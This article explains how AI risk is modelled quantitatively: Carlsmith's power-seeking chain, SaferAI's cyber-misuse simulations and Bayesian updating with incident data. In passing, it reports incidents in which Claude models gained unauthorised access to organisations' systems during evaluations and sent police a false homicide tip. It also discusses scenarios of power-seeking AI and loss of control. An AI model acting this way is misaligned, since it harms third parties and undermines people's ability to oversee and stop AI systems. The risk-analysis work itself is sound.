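No published AI risk model appears to use a cut or semi-modular posterior by name. Forecasters usually multiply the probabilities of successive stages, connect claims in a Bayesian network, or simulate outcomes from separately estimated inputs. The choice determines whether information about harm can change an estimate of capability, which is the feedback a cut would remove.

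### Multiplying the stages

The best-known model that multiplies probabilities comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith split the risk of AI systems permanently disempowering humanity by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI systems that plan and act on their own becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
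| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and very damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

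The product is about 5%. Carlsmith revised the overall figure to more than 10% in 2022.

The calculation applies the chain rule of probability:

P(A₁, …, A₆) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(A₆ | A₁, …, A₅)

The rule is exact even when the stages are dependent, but each probability must be conditional on *all* the earlier stages, which is hard to do in one's head. To estimate the fifth stage, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which the first four came true and judge how likely the fifth would then be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls the usual failure the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people list many stages, give each a moderate probability, and forget how much the earlier stages should change their minds about the later ones. Small differences at each stage compound quickly, so six stages at 60% give 5% overall and six at 80% give 26%.

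A single number per stage also hides uncertainty about that number, which is the subject of Bates's essay *Dissolving AI Risk*. Suppose that each of six stages has a true probability of either 30% or 90%, with even odds and independently of the others. Each stage averages 60%, so the average product is again about 5%. That average doesn't show that the product is 2% or less in about two-thirds of cases, or that more than half of the average comes from the 11% of cases in which at least five stages are at 90%.

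Other products use fewer factors. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues that matches the division into capability, misuse and harm modules:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

In all these cases, the forecaster supplies every factor and then multiplies them. New information about the last factor doesn't change the first unless the forecaster revises it by hand.

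### Connecting claims in a network

A Bayesian network is a graphical model whose arrows form no loops, with a probability for each value of each quantity given the values of its parents (the quantities with arrows pointing to it). The probability of a complete set of values is the product

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

Carlsmith's chain fits this form. The gain from writing it as a network is that software can take evidence about any quantity and update all the others, including those upstream. With Carlsmith's original numbers, for example, learning that no catastrophe had occurred by 2070 would lower the probability of the first premise from 65% to 63%:

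(0.65 − 0.051) / (1 − 0.051) = 0.63

This is the full posterior at work, and the shift is small because the model already made a catastrophe unlikely.

Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander turned Carlsmith's premises into an interactive probabilistic model in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), so that readers could enter their own assumptions. Jackson and others later proposed a network for estimating the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a threshold at which a regulator would act, for instance by pausing a deployment. The network, which a subsequent paper describes (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026), includes defences as well as attackers' abilities.

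A yes-or-no quantity in a Bayesian network needs one conditional probability for each combination of its parents' values, so three yes-or-no parents require 8 and ten require 1,024. Jackson and colleagues add that experts have little historical data for estimating these probabilities, and that a network without loops can't show attackers and defenders reacting to each other unless the modeller extends it.

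### How SaferAI builds a cyber risk model

The most detailed published attempt to get from test scores to harm comes from SaferAI, the AI risk management organisation where most of Touzet and colleagues work. In December 2025 it reported results from nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime and espionage, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe. Each model covers one combination of attacker, target and type of attack, and estimates

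annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Each term is a *risk factor*, an estimated quantity in a risk model. The team further splits the probability of success into at most 14 steps, all of which must succeed for the attack to succeed. The steps come from a standard public catalogue of attackers' aims.

SaferAI draws each model as a Bayesian network but uses the network for simulation. The root node is a benchmark score, recorded as the hardest task an AI system can complete. SaferAI ranked the tasks in two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, by difficulty and tied each risk factor to one of the benchmarks. A user can fix the score at a known value or give it a distribution. The distributions of the other factors depend on the score, so one model covers both existing AI systems and hypothetical better ones.

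Write B for the benchmark score and sᵢ for success at step i. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is

P(success | B) = ∏ P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

The estimate for each step depends only on the step before it. This is exact if, given that the previous step succeeded, learning that the earlier steps also succeeded would not change the estimate.

Murray and colleagues warn that the resulting network "cannot be used for arbitrary inference", because experts estimate how likely a step is to succeed after the previous one succeeds, but not after it fails. Suppose that step 1 succeeds half the time and that step 2 then succeeds 40% of the time. Both succeed in 20% of attempts, which is all the forward calculation needs. But if someone observes that step 2 succeeded, the probability that step 1 did too could be anywhere from 29% to 100%, depending on how often step 2 succeeds after step 1 fails,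 which the experts weren't asked. It would be easier to update the network on counts of completed attacks, since it does give a probability of overall success, though this would still require a model of how attacks get reported.

### From expert judgement to a distribution

Murray and colleagues first used incident statistics, case studies and threat reports to set a baseline for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. One specialist reviewed each baseline model. To test this process, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three.

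No dataset links benchmark scores to real attacks, so the next step relies on judgement. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on one of the nine models, which concerns ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten risk factors at each of five difficulty levels. For each set, the expert imagined an AI system that could complete tasks up to that level and gave four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. To save effort, the team didn't ask about any probability with a baseline of 85% or more.

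For the other eight models, SaferAI simulated experts by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5, a recent Anthropic model at the time, with five descriptions of cybersecurity specialists. A human expert then checked for implausible answers.

A fitting procedure turns each expert's answers into a distribution. For probabilities it uses the beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, it uses the PERT distribution, a version of the beta with a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6. The procedure sets m to the expert's best guess and fits a and b to the expert's stated interval.

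The simulation then repeats four steps many times:

1. Set the benchmark score.
2. Pick one expert at random, with equal chances.
3. Draw a value for every risk factor from that expert's distributions.
4. Multiply the values to get the expected annual harm.

Drawing all the factors from one expert keeps that expert's estimates together. Suppose expert A expects 1,000 attempts a year and a 1% success rate, and expert B expects 4,000 attempts and a 4% success rate. A then expects 10 successful attacks a year and B expects 160, an average of 85. Drawing each factor from a random expert would also pair 1,000 attempts with a 4% success rate and 4,000 with 1%, combinations neither expert believes, and the average would fall to 62.5.

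Once the simulation has fixed the score and picked an expert, however, it draws the factors independently. Murray and colleagues name this as a limitation. They don't model any link between the probability of success and the number of attackers, for example, although more people would presumably try an attack that usually works. The shared benchmark score accounts for some dependence, since a higher score can raise several factors together, but the factors have no further connection at a given score. Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models assume independence and that the assumption "is rarely justified", because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack tends to be good at others. They also explain why modellers put up with it. Five parameters have 10 pairwise correlations and ten have 45, and somebody has to estimate each one. (The effect of such links on a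 product of probabilities comes up again when modules share parameters.)

SaferAI also faced the problem of joining whole models. One of its nine models covers criminals who steal login details and sell them. Much of the harm comes when the buyers use those details, and the team estimated that part only roughly. Murray and colleagues suggest using this model's output as an input to another, such as the ransomware model.

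### What the nine models gave

The team ran the models at two levels of AI capability. The lower level matched the best results available in October 2025, which were 55% of tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The higher level represented an AI system that could solve essentially everything in both benchmarks. At the lower level, AI raised the expected harm above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in phishing. The estimates rose further at the higher level.

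Murray and colleagues also divided the increase among the four main factors. Because the factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. If the number of attackers doubles and the probability of success quadruples, the first accounts for a third of the growth and the second for two-thirds. No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

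In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected harm fell when attackers used the AI systems of 2025. This was partly because the simulated experts thought clumsy AI tools might hinder attackers. The rest of the drop comes from how the model combines its parts. The baseline distributions were often wide, with a long tail of high values, and the simulated experts tended to replace them with narrow, symmetrical ones. This can lower the expected value even if no one believes that AI reduces the risk. For example, a baseline PERT distribution with a minimum of 2, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 198 has a mean of 40. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value by 20%, to 12, but gives a range of 6 to 18, the mean falls by 70%, to 12.

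In the one model that used both human and simulated experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. The increases in total risk based on the human experts' estimates were sometimes more than ten times as large as those based on the simulated experts'. The human experts weren't a fully reliable standard either. Those far from the group's average should have reported wider intervals, but the correlation between distance and width ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The relative results also call for some caution, because a narrow interval from a simulated expert can reverse the sign of an effect.

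### Beyond cybercrime

SaferAI intended the method for other risks as well, but the inputs are worse outside cybersecurity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) considers how to apply the method to biological risk, which has no equivalent of the public records of software flaws and breaches. Experts would have to reason about attacks that have never happened, so elicitation would become the main source of estimates. The final step would still be a simulation that multiplies uncertain probabilities along a chain. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, SaferAI belongs to a consortium that will supply the EU AI Office with threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. SaferAI does not appear to have published a finished biological model.

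Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), a team that includes a SaferAI researcher, set the method aside for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop what AI systems do. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, they argue that every stage of the method fails for this risk because there is no agreed list of steps to assign probabilities to, no catastrophic case has ever occurred, and tests of whether AI systems are inclined to misbehave are too immature to use as inputs.

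Carlucci and colleagues applied qualitative methods from industries such as aviation to an invented but typical AI company that uses an AI agent to write its own code. These methods look for hazards that arise between components even when no single component has failed. For instance, they found that AI companies' published safety frameworks give someone authority to widen an AI system's deployment but name no counterpart with authority to narrow it. This finding is useful, but it isn't a factor that can be multiplied by another. When the danger lies in the connections between parts, estimating each part separately may miss it, and neither a cut posterior nor a full posterior would recover it.

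### Simulating timelines

Forecasters also simulate when AI might reach certain abilities. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, used simulations of when an AI system would outperform the best human programmers. One of them started from the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a chosen success rate, here 80%. Each run sampled values for inputs such as the horizon needed to outperform those programmers and the time the horizon takes to double, then calculated a date.

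The pseudonymous blogger titotal attacked these models in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One target was the assumption, in some of the runs, that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then k doublings take

10T × (1 − 0.9ᵏ)

which never exceeds 10T. With T at 4 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Ten doublings take 26 months and thirty take 38, so making the starting horizon a million times shorter delays the result by only about a year. At a constant 4 months per doubling, the delay would be 80 months. The shape of the curve does most of the work in such runs, and uncertainty about the starting point, which a simulation can represent very carefully, hardly matters.

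The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released a replacement called the AI Futures Model at the end of 2025. In this model, automating more of the coding speeds up AI research, which leads to further automation. This feedback is causal and happens inside the simulated world. A cut would not affect it, because a cut blocks only feedback from *data*.

### Is forward simulation already a cut?

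SaferAI's procedure is a *forward simulation*: it draws upstream quantities first and downstream quantities given them, and no downstream data revise the upstream draws. That sounds like a cut posterior, and for φ it amounts to the same thing. For η it does not. In the notation of the earlier sections, the three distributions are:

| Method | Distribution of φ | Distribution of η given φ |
|---|---|---|
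| Forward simulation | p(φ given Z) | p(η given φ) |
| Cut posterior | p(φ given Z) | p(η given Y, φ) |
| Full posterior | p(φ given Z, Y) | p(η given Y, φ) |

If there are no downstream data, Y drops out of the table and all three rows are the same. A forecaster with no record of harms who simulates forward has therefore computed the full posterior, and there is nothing to cut. This covers much of the work on catastrophes, provided that the forecaster really has no relevant data. (A record of years without a catastrophe counts as data.)

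The methods give different results when Y exists and the forecaster leaves it out. In the version of the cyberattack case where the builders assign 95% probability to full reporting, forward simulation is the "Y ignored" row of the earlier table. It matches the cut on φ but leaves η at its prior. The expected number of reports from next year's 20 attempts is 10.6 under forward simulation, 4.2 under the cut posterior and 4.0 under the full posterior. The records show 4, so forward simulation repeats a mistake that the available data would have corrected, and it protects φ no better than the cut does.

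SaferAI's models use incident statistics in the baseline for individual factors, such as damage per attack. The team has not compared a model's combined output with total recorded losses, or used that comparison to update the factors together. Murray and colleagues do describe an informal version of this check. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly harm estimates show no effect, the modellers should review their parameters and assumptions. They would then decide, case by case, which part of the model caused the mismatch.

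Information about harm can also influence upstream estimates through the experts' judgment, without any formula. Before the experts estimated how AI would change each factor, the team gave them base rates, incident reports and similar past cases. An expert who thinks reported losses are low may lower the probability of a step for that reason. Forward simulation can't block this feedback because it happens before the simulation runs.

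The published runs of SaferAI's network fix the benchmark score, so even under a full posterior, loss data could update only the other factors. Murray and colleagues want to replace the single score with a latent variable, an unobserved level of capability that several benchmarks measure imperfectly. That variable would be a true φ, because it would still be uncertain after testing and downstream data could revise it.

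### Why not ask for the total?

A more basic objection is that building a model from parts may be unnecessary. In an online discussion of SaferAI's models, a critic suggested describing an AI system to cybersecurity experts and asking them for the median annual risk. The critic expected this to give better estimates, because experts would allow for reactions that the formula, a product of fixed factors, leaves out. For example, many more people will attempt an attack if it turns out to be very profitable, and defenders will spend more if losses mount.

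Krys, who replied for SaferAI, agreed about the missing reactions and said the models' biggest drawback was probably that they are static. Copulas could represent some of the dependence, but experts would have to estimate extra parameters, and a badly estimated dependence might be worse than leaving it out. Krys was not convinced that asking experts for the total risk would work better. In SaferAI's workshops, experts found narrow questions easier to think about but still often interpreted the same question differently. If asked about total risk, each might picture a different scenario.

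The critic did not accept that easier agreement counts in favour of asking narrow questions. If experts agree on every narrow question but still disagree about the total, the critic argued, they disagree about how to combine the answers, and SaferAI has hidden that disagreement by choosing the formula itself. Krys answered that narrow questions at least separate real disagreement from misunderstanding. But Krys had no good argument against the possibility that averaging over experts' different pictures is an advantage, and said SaferAI had not tested it. The studies that favour breaking a question down date from the 1980s and 1990s, and Krys conceded that they may not apply to this kind of model.

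Other work has produced usable estimates by asking people directly about the final harm. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems reached several specified capabilities. Because this method goes straight from capability to harm, it needs no assumption about how the intermediate steps combine, but defenders can't use the result to identify which step to block.

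Direct estimates can also fail to resolve a disagreement. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of worried specialists gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and a group of mainly forecasters with strong track records gave 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much after working with the other. They looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

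The critic's argument about accuracy is stronger for now, because SaferAI admits that its formula omits important effects and has no test showing that the detailed estimates make up for the omissions. SaferAI's stronger reason for keeping the parts separate is that it wants to know where the risk comes from, which a total alone doesn't show. Krys says SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the totals to calibrate the detailed models. The experts' totals would then serve as Y, and SaferAI would have to decide whether a surprisingly low total should change its estimates of what AI systems can do, or only its estimates of what happens afterwards.

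## What would a cut change in an AI risk estimate?

A forecaster wants to predict how many harmful incidents an AI system will cause next year. All the numbers in this example are invented. The system's capability, φ, is either low or high, and the forecaster starts with even odds. The evaluation results, Z, are four times as probable if φ is high as if it is low, so updating on the evaluations alone gives a probability of 0.80 for high capability.

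The number of incidents each year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with a mean of 1 if φ is low and 4 if φ is high. The forecaster sees only detected incidents, and gives a 90% probability that the detection rate, η, is 1 and a 10% probability that it is 1/4. Last year's record, Y, contains one incident.

The number of detected incidents also follows a Poisson distribution. Its mean, m, is the incident rate multiplied by η, so the probability of detecting exactly one incident is m × e⁻ᵐ.

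| Capability | Every incident detected | A quarter detected | Average, weighted 90 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.368 (mean 1) | 0.195 (mean 0.25) | 0.351 |
| High | 0.073 (mean 4) | 0.368 (mean 1) | 0.103 |

The last column is the feedback term, p(Y | φ). It favours low capability by 3.4 to 1, so the odds on high capability fall from 4 to 4/3.4, or about 1.2. The full posterior probability of high capability is therefore 0.54. The cut posterior omits the feedback term, so its probability stays at 0.80.

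At γ = 0.5, halfway along the scale from cut to full, the forecaster takes the square root of each probability in the middle two columns before averaging. The averages become 0.590 and 0.304, the odds on high are 2.06, and the probability is 0.67. (The other versions of the semi-modular posterior give 0.67 or 0.68, so the choice of version hardly matters here.)

If the forecaster knew that only a quarter of incidents come to light, one detected incident would be evidence *for* high capability, because it would be 1.9 times as probable under high capability as under low. The estimate would then be 0.88.

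The expected number of incidents next year is 1 + 3 × P(high).

| Method | P(high) | Expected incidents | P(a quarter detected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 0.54 | 2.6 | 22% |
| Semi-modular, γ = 0.5 | 0.67 | 3.0 | 26% |
| Cut posterior | 0.80 | 3.4 | 30% |
| Forward simulation | 0.80 | 3.4 | 10% |
| Detection rate known to be a quarter | 0.88 | 3.6 | 100% |

The record still updates the detection rate in the cut posterior. The probability that this rate is one quarter is 36% if φ is high and 6% if φ is low. Weighting these by 0.80 and 0.20 gives 30%, three times the starting figure. Forward simulation leaves the probability at 10%, so it predicts 3.1 detected incidents next year, compared with 2.5 under the cut posterior.

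The gap between 2.6 and 3.4 incidents could easily change a decision. Suppose a safeguard would prevent half of all incidents and costs the same as 1.5 incidents. It is worth buying under the cut posterior, where it would prevent 1.7 incidents, but not under the full posterior, where it would prevent 1.3.

More years of records would not show whether capability is high or low. Suppose the record averages one detected incident a year for decades. Low capability with complete detection and high capability with a quarter of incidents detected both predict exactly that average, so the record can't separate them. It does rule out the other two combinations. The odds on high capability then settle at 4 × 0.1/0.9, a probability of 0.31. The full posterior ends up further from the evaluations than it was after one year, and the whole shift comes from the forecaster's initial guess about detection.

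### If the evaluations are wrong instead

Now suppose that detection really is complete and the evaluations are wrong. Perhaps the testers used tasks from the system's training data, and sound tests would have favoured low capability by 4 to 1. With both modules correct, the odds of high capability are 1/4 × 0.073/0.368, a probability of 0.05, and the expected number of incidents is 1.1.

The cut posterior's 0.80 is now much further from the right answer than the full posterior's 0.54. Neither value is good, but the incident record moves the full posterior in the right direction, and the cut prevents that. Cutting the other way, so that φ depends only on the incident record, would have given 0.23.

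So the forecaster needs a view about which fault is more likely. If detection is the problem, the right answer is 0.88, and cutting reduces the error from 0.34 to 0.08. If the evaluations are the problem, cutting raises the error from 0.49 to 0.75. Cutting lowers the expected squared error only if the forecaster thinks the detection fault is at least three times as likely as the evaluation fault. It lowers the expected absolute error whenever the forecaster thinks the detection fault is the more likely of the two, because the cut moves the estimate by the same 0.26 in both cases.

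### Repairing the incident module

In this example the forecaster knows that the doubtful-looking assumption is the 90% confidence that someone detects every incident, so the obvious response is to change it. With even odds on the two detection rates, the feedback term is 0.281 for low capability and 0.221 for high, so it now favours low capability by only 1.3 to 1. The ordinary full posterior then gives high capability a probability of 0.76, and the expected number of incidents is 3.3.

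That is close to the cut posterior's 0.80, but the repaired model discards no information, which helps more when the record is more informative. If the record had contained four incidents, the repaired model's probability of high capability would have been 0.98, while the cut posterior's would have stayed at 0.80. Four detections are very unlikely under low capability, because the mean number detected is then at most 1 at either detection rate.

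Frazier and Nott suggest a related repair for when the modeller can't write down a better likelihood. They replace the suspect module's likelihood with a loss function that captures only the most important features of the data, then check whether this removes the conflict between the cut and full posteriors. By that test the repair here works well, because it shrinks the gap between the two posteriors from 0.26 to 0.04.

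I would read a small gap with caution, though.

  

The gap also closes when a module is so vague that it provides little information about φ. The comparison treats the cut posterior as the standard, so if the evaluations are faulty, this repair moves the estimate from 0.54 to 0.76 when the right answer is 0.05.

Direct evidence about η would be better than a wider prior. Staff could stage mock incidents and count how many the monitors catch. In this two-value model, a single miss would rule out complete detection and take the probability of high capability to 0.88.

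### Reporting a range

A forecaster who can't defend any odds on the detection rate can fix η at each plausible value and report the results. For one detected incident, the odds on high capability are

4 × 4e⁻³ᵑ = 16e⁻³ᵑ

where the first 4 comes from the evaluations and the rest from the incident record. Complete detection gives a probability of 0.44 and a quarter gives 0.88. At η = 0.46 the record is equally probable under low and high capability, so the full posterior equals the cut posterior. Below that rate, one detected incident raises the estimate.

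Any weighting of the two original detection rates gives an answer between 0.44 and 0.88, because the full posterior is then an average of those two results. This range corresponds to 2.3 to 3.6 expected incidents. The safeguard would prevent 1.2 to 1.8 incidents at a cost of 1.5, so the forecaster can tell the buyer that the decision depends on the detection rate. The forecaster could not tell this from 0.54 or 0.80 alone.

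Partial knowledge narrows the range. A forecaster who is at least 90% sure of complete detection can report a range of 0.44 to 0.54. But doubts about the other module widen the range quickly. If the evaluations might favour either side by 4 to 1, it runs from 0.05 to 0.88, which reflects the forecaster's uncertainty but is too wide to be much use.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a broader case for reporting two numbers. It distinguishes randomness from ignorance and argues that ignorance dominates in forecasts of AI catastrophe. Lohn gives the example of an observer who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. From those three sides, the observer might estimate the chance of a star at 1/3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence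 for a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides are known to be blank, so the chance of a star could be at most 4/6, which Lohn calls Plausibility. The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents the observer's ignorance about the three unseen sides.

The same probability can reflect very different states of knowledge, and a policymaker would want to know which one the expert meant. In Lohn's scheme, an expert's certainty in a catastrophe, certainty in no catastrophe, and ignorance sum to 1, and the probability depends only on the ratio of the first two. Certainties of 0.25 and 0.75 with no ignorance give a probability of 0.25. So do certainties of 0.001 and 0.003 with ignorance of 0.996. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second.

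Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability. The problem arises when the combined sources conflict. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and assign all their remaining certainty to no catastrophe. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting combinations and rescales the rest, which gives 0.042 for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance and gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn acknowledges such varied results are an important shortcoming, and says the main purpose is to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately.

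The range from 0.44 to 0.88 is simpler than Belief and Plausibility because each end is an ordinary posterior under a stated detection rate, so no special rule for combining evidence is needed. That seems preferable for a model with one doubtful assumption. Lohn's approach has more to offer when experts can't say what the alternatives are. Lohn also accepts that ordinary probability often suits cyber intrusions, which are common enough to provide statistics.

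### How far can forecasters trust evaluations?

The example gave the evaluations a precise weight of 4 to 1. Real evaluations don't have such a precise weight, and by late 2026 many were too easy to measure what AI systems could do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. METR, a nonprofit evaluator where Cotra works, estimated that the model succeeded half the time at software tasks that take a human expert about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test suite had few tasks left that were too hard for the model.

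METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, and its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, but that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates and few tasks test judgement.

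Those estimates affect the level of capability much more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) propagated the uncertainty in human task times through METR's analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such a shift is a problem for a risk model because φ is a level of capability.

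The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A risk model that treats all tenfold increases as equal gains in capability will be wrong about some of them.

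Tests may also overstate how well models perform at work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because they compare different kinds of task and because Naam had to reconstruct the METR horizons from another index. Still, overstating performance in this way would make high capability look more probable than it is, as in the reversed example.

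Forecasters outside the companies also can't see much of the best evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations even for people who saw it. An outsider who turns such an assessment into odds of 4 to 1 adds precision that the evaluators didn't have.

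### How complete are incident records?

The evidence on incidents points more clearly towards undercounting. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incident to April. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

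Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August among transcripts that its first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million more closely, and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that duties to report serious incidents begin only when a company knows about them, and that finding out about them is expensive.

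Less serious cases also took time to surface. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this and other unintended actions on real websites into four categories, and describes them as the cases identified "to date".

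Delays like these can change a full posterior sharply. Anthropic's count of unauthorised-access incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations rose from zero to four between late July and early September, although all four had happened before the review began. If the record in the invented example changed from no incidents to four, the full posterior's probability of high capability would rise from 0.34 to 0.98, while the cut posterior's would stay at 0.80. That stability is a good argument for cutting when a forecaster has to publish before the record is complete.

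Apart from the problem of detection, the count depends on what the forecaster treats as one incident. The three incidents in the July review involved six evaluation runs, four of which affected the same organisation. All four incidents occurred in environments that the same partner built and mistakenly left open to the internet. A Poisson model assumes that incidents are independent, which is false if one misconfiguration produces several of them. Incidents outside a company's own tests are also hard to attribute. Murray and colleagues note that there is little data on realised harm that can be linked directly to AI. They make an exception for biological weapons, where the lack of recent attacks puts an upper limit on the risk.

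### What to do when both modules are doubtful

A cut would protect the evaluations from the incident record, but the evidence doesn't show that the evaluations warrant full protection. The evidence better supports repairing both modules. The main fault in the incident record has a known direction, so the forecaster can correct for it by giving more weight to low detection rates. The evaluations need to have less influence on φ.

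Suppose the forecaster halves the evaluations' odds from 4:1 to 2:1 and keeps even odds on the two detection rates. The probability of high capability is then 0.61, with 2.8 expected incidents. A cut with the same weakened evaluations gives 0.67, and the original incident module, which assigns 90% probability to complete detection, gives 0.37. Once the detection rate is uncertain enough, cutting changes the probability by only 0.06, less than the 0.13 change from halving the evaluations' odds under a cut.

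Measuring the detection rate would help more than either adjustment, and one way to measure it is to repeat the search. Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents now known, a detection rate of 75% if the later scan missed nothing. The true rate could be lower, because both searches relied partly on AI review and might have missed the same kinds of incident. This method also works only where someone has kept the transcripts.

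## What happens when modules share parameters, data or experts?

The worked examples so far had two modules and one shared parameter. An AI risk model usually has more modules, and one uncertain capability can affect several of them. Multiplying the modules' estimates as if they were independent can give an answer several times too low, whether or not the modeller cuts any feedback.

### One unknown behind several steps

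Suppose an attack has three steps, each with an average success probability of 0.5. If the three probabilities are unrelated, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5³, or 0.125. Now suppose that one unknown, such as how capable the AI system is, makes all three probabilities 0.1 or all three 0.9, and the two cases are equally likely. Each step still has an average success probability of 0.5, but the attack succeeds with probability (0.1³ + 0.9³) / 2 = 0.365, nearly three times as high.

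The difference comes from *covariance*, which measures how far two quantities tend to be above or below their averages together. For any two uncertain quantities A and B,

E[AB] = E[A] E[B] + Cov(A, B)

If A and B are the same unknown X, with mean m and variance σ², the covariance is simply σ², so E[X²] = m² + σ². For three steps the rule becomes

E[X³] = m³ + 3mσ² + E[(X − m)³]

The last term is zero for a symmetric distribution. In the example, m is 0.5 and σ² is 0.16, so the total is 0.125 + 0.24 = 0.365.

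The error grows quickly with the number of steps. Over 14 steps, the independent product is about 0.00006 and the correct figure is 0.11, about 1,900 times higher. Even mild shared uncertainty, where the steps all have probability 0.4 or all have probability 0.6, raises the three-step figure by 12% and the 14-step figure more than sixfold.

Asking for the probability of each step given that all earlier steps succeeded would avoid the problem. Someone who knows that the first step succeeded should suspect that the system is capable, and so should give the second step a probability of 0.82. If the second also succeeded, they should give the third 0.89. The product, 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, is again 0.365. Conditioning only on the step just before, as SaferAI's models do, would give a similar result for three steps, 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.336. But over 14 steps it would give 0.04, about a third of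 the correct figure.

Covariance can also be negative. If the same advance in AI helps defenders, an attacker might have a 0.9 chance of breaking in and a 0.1 chance of going unnoticed, or the reverse, with both cases equally likely. The attacker then does both 9% of the time. Treating the two as independent and multiplying their average chances of 0.5 gives 25%, which is too high.

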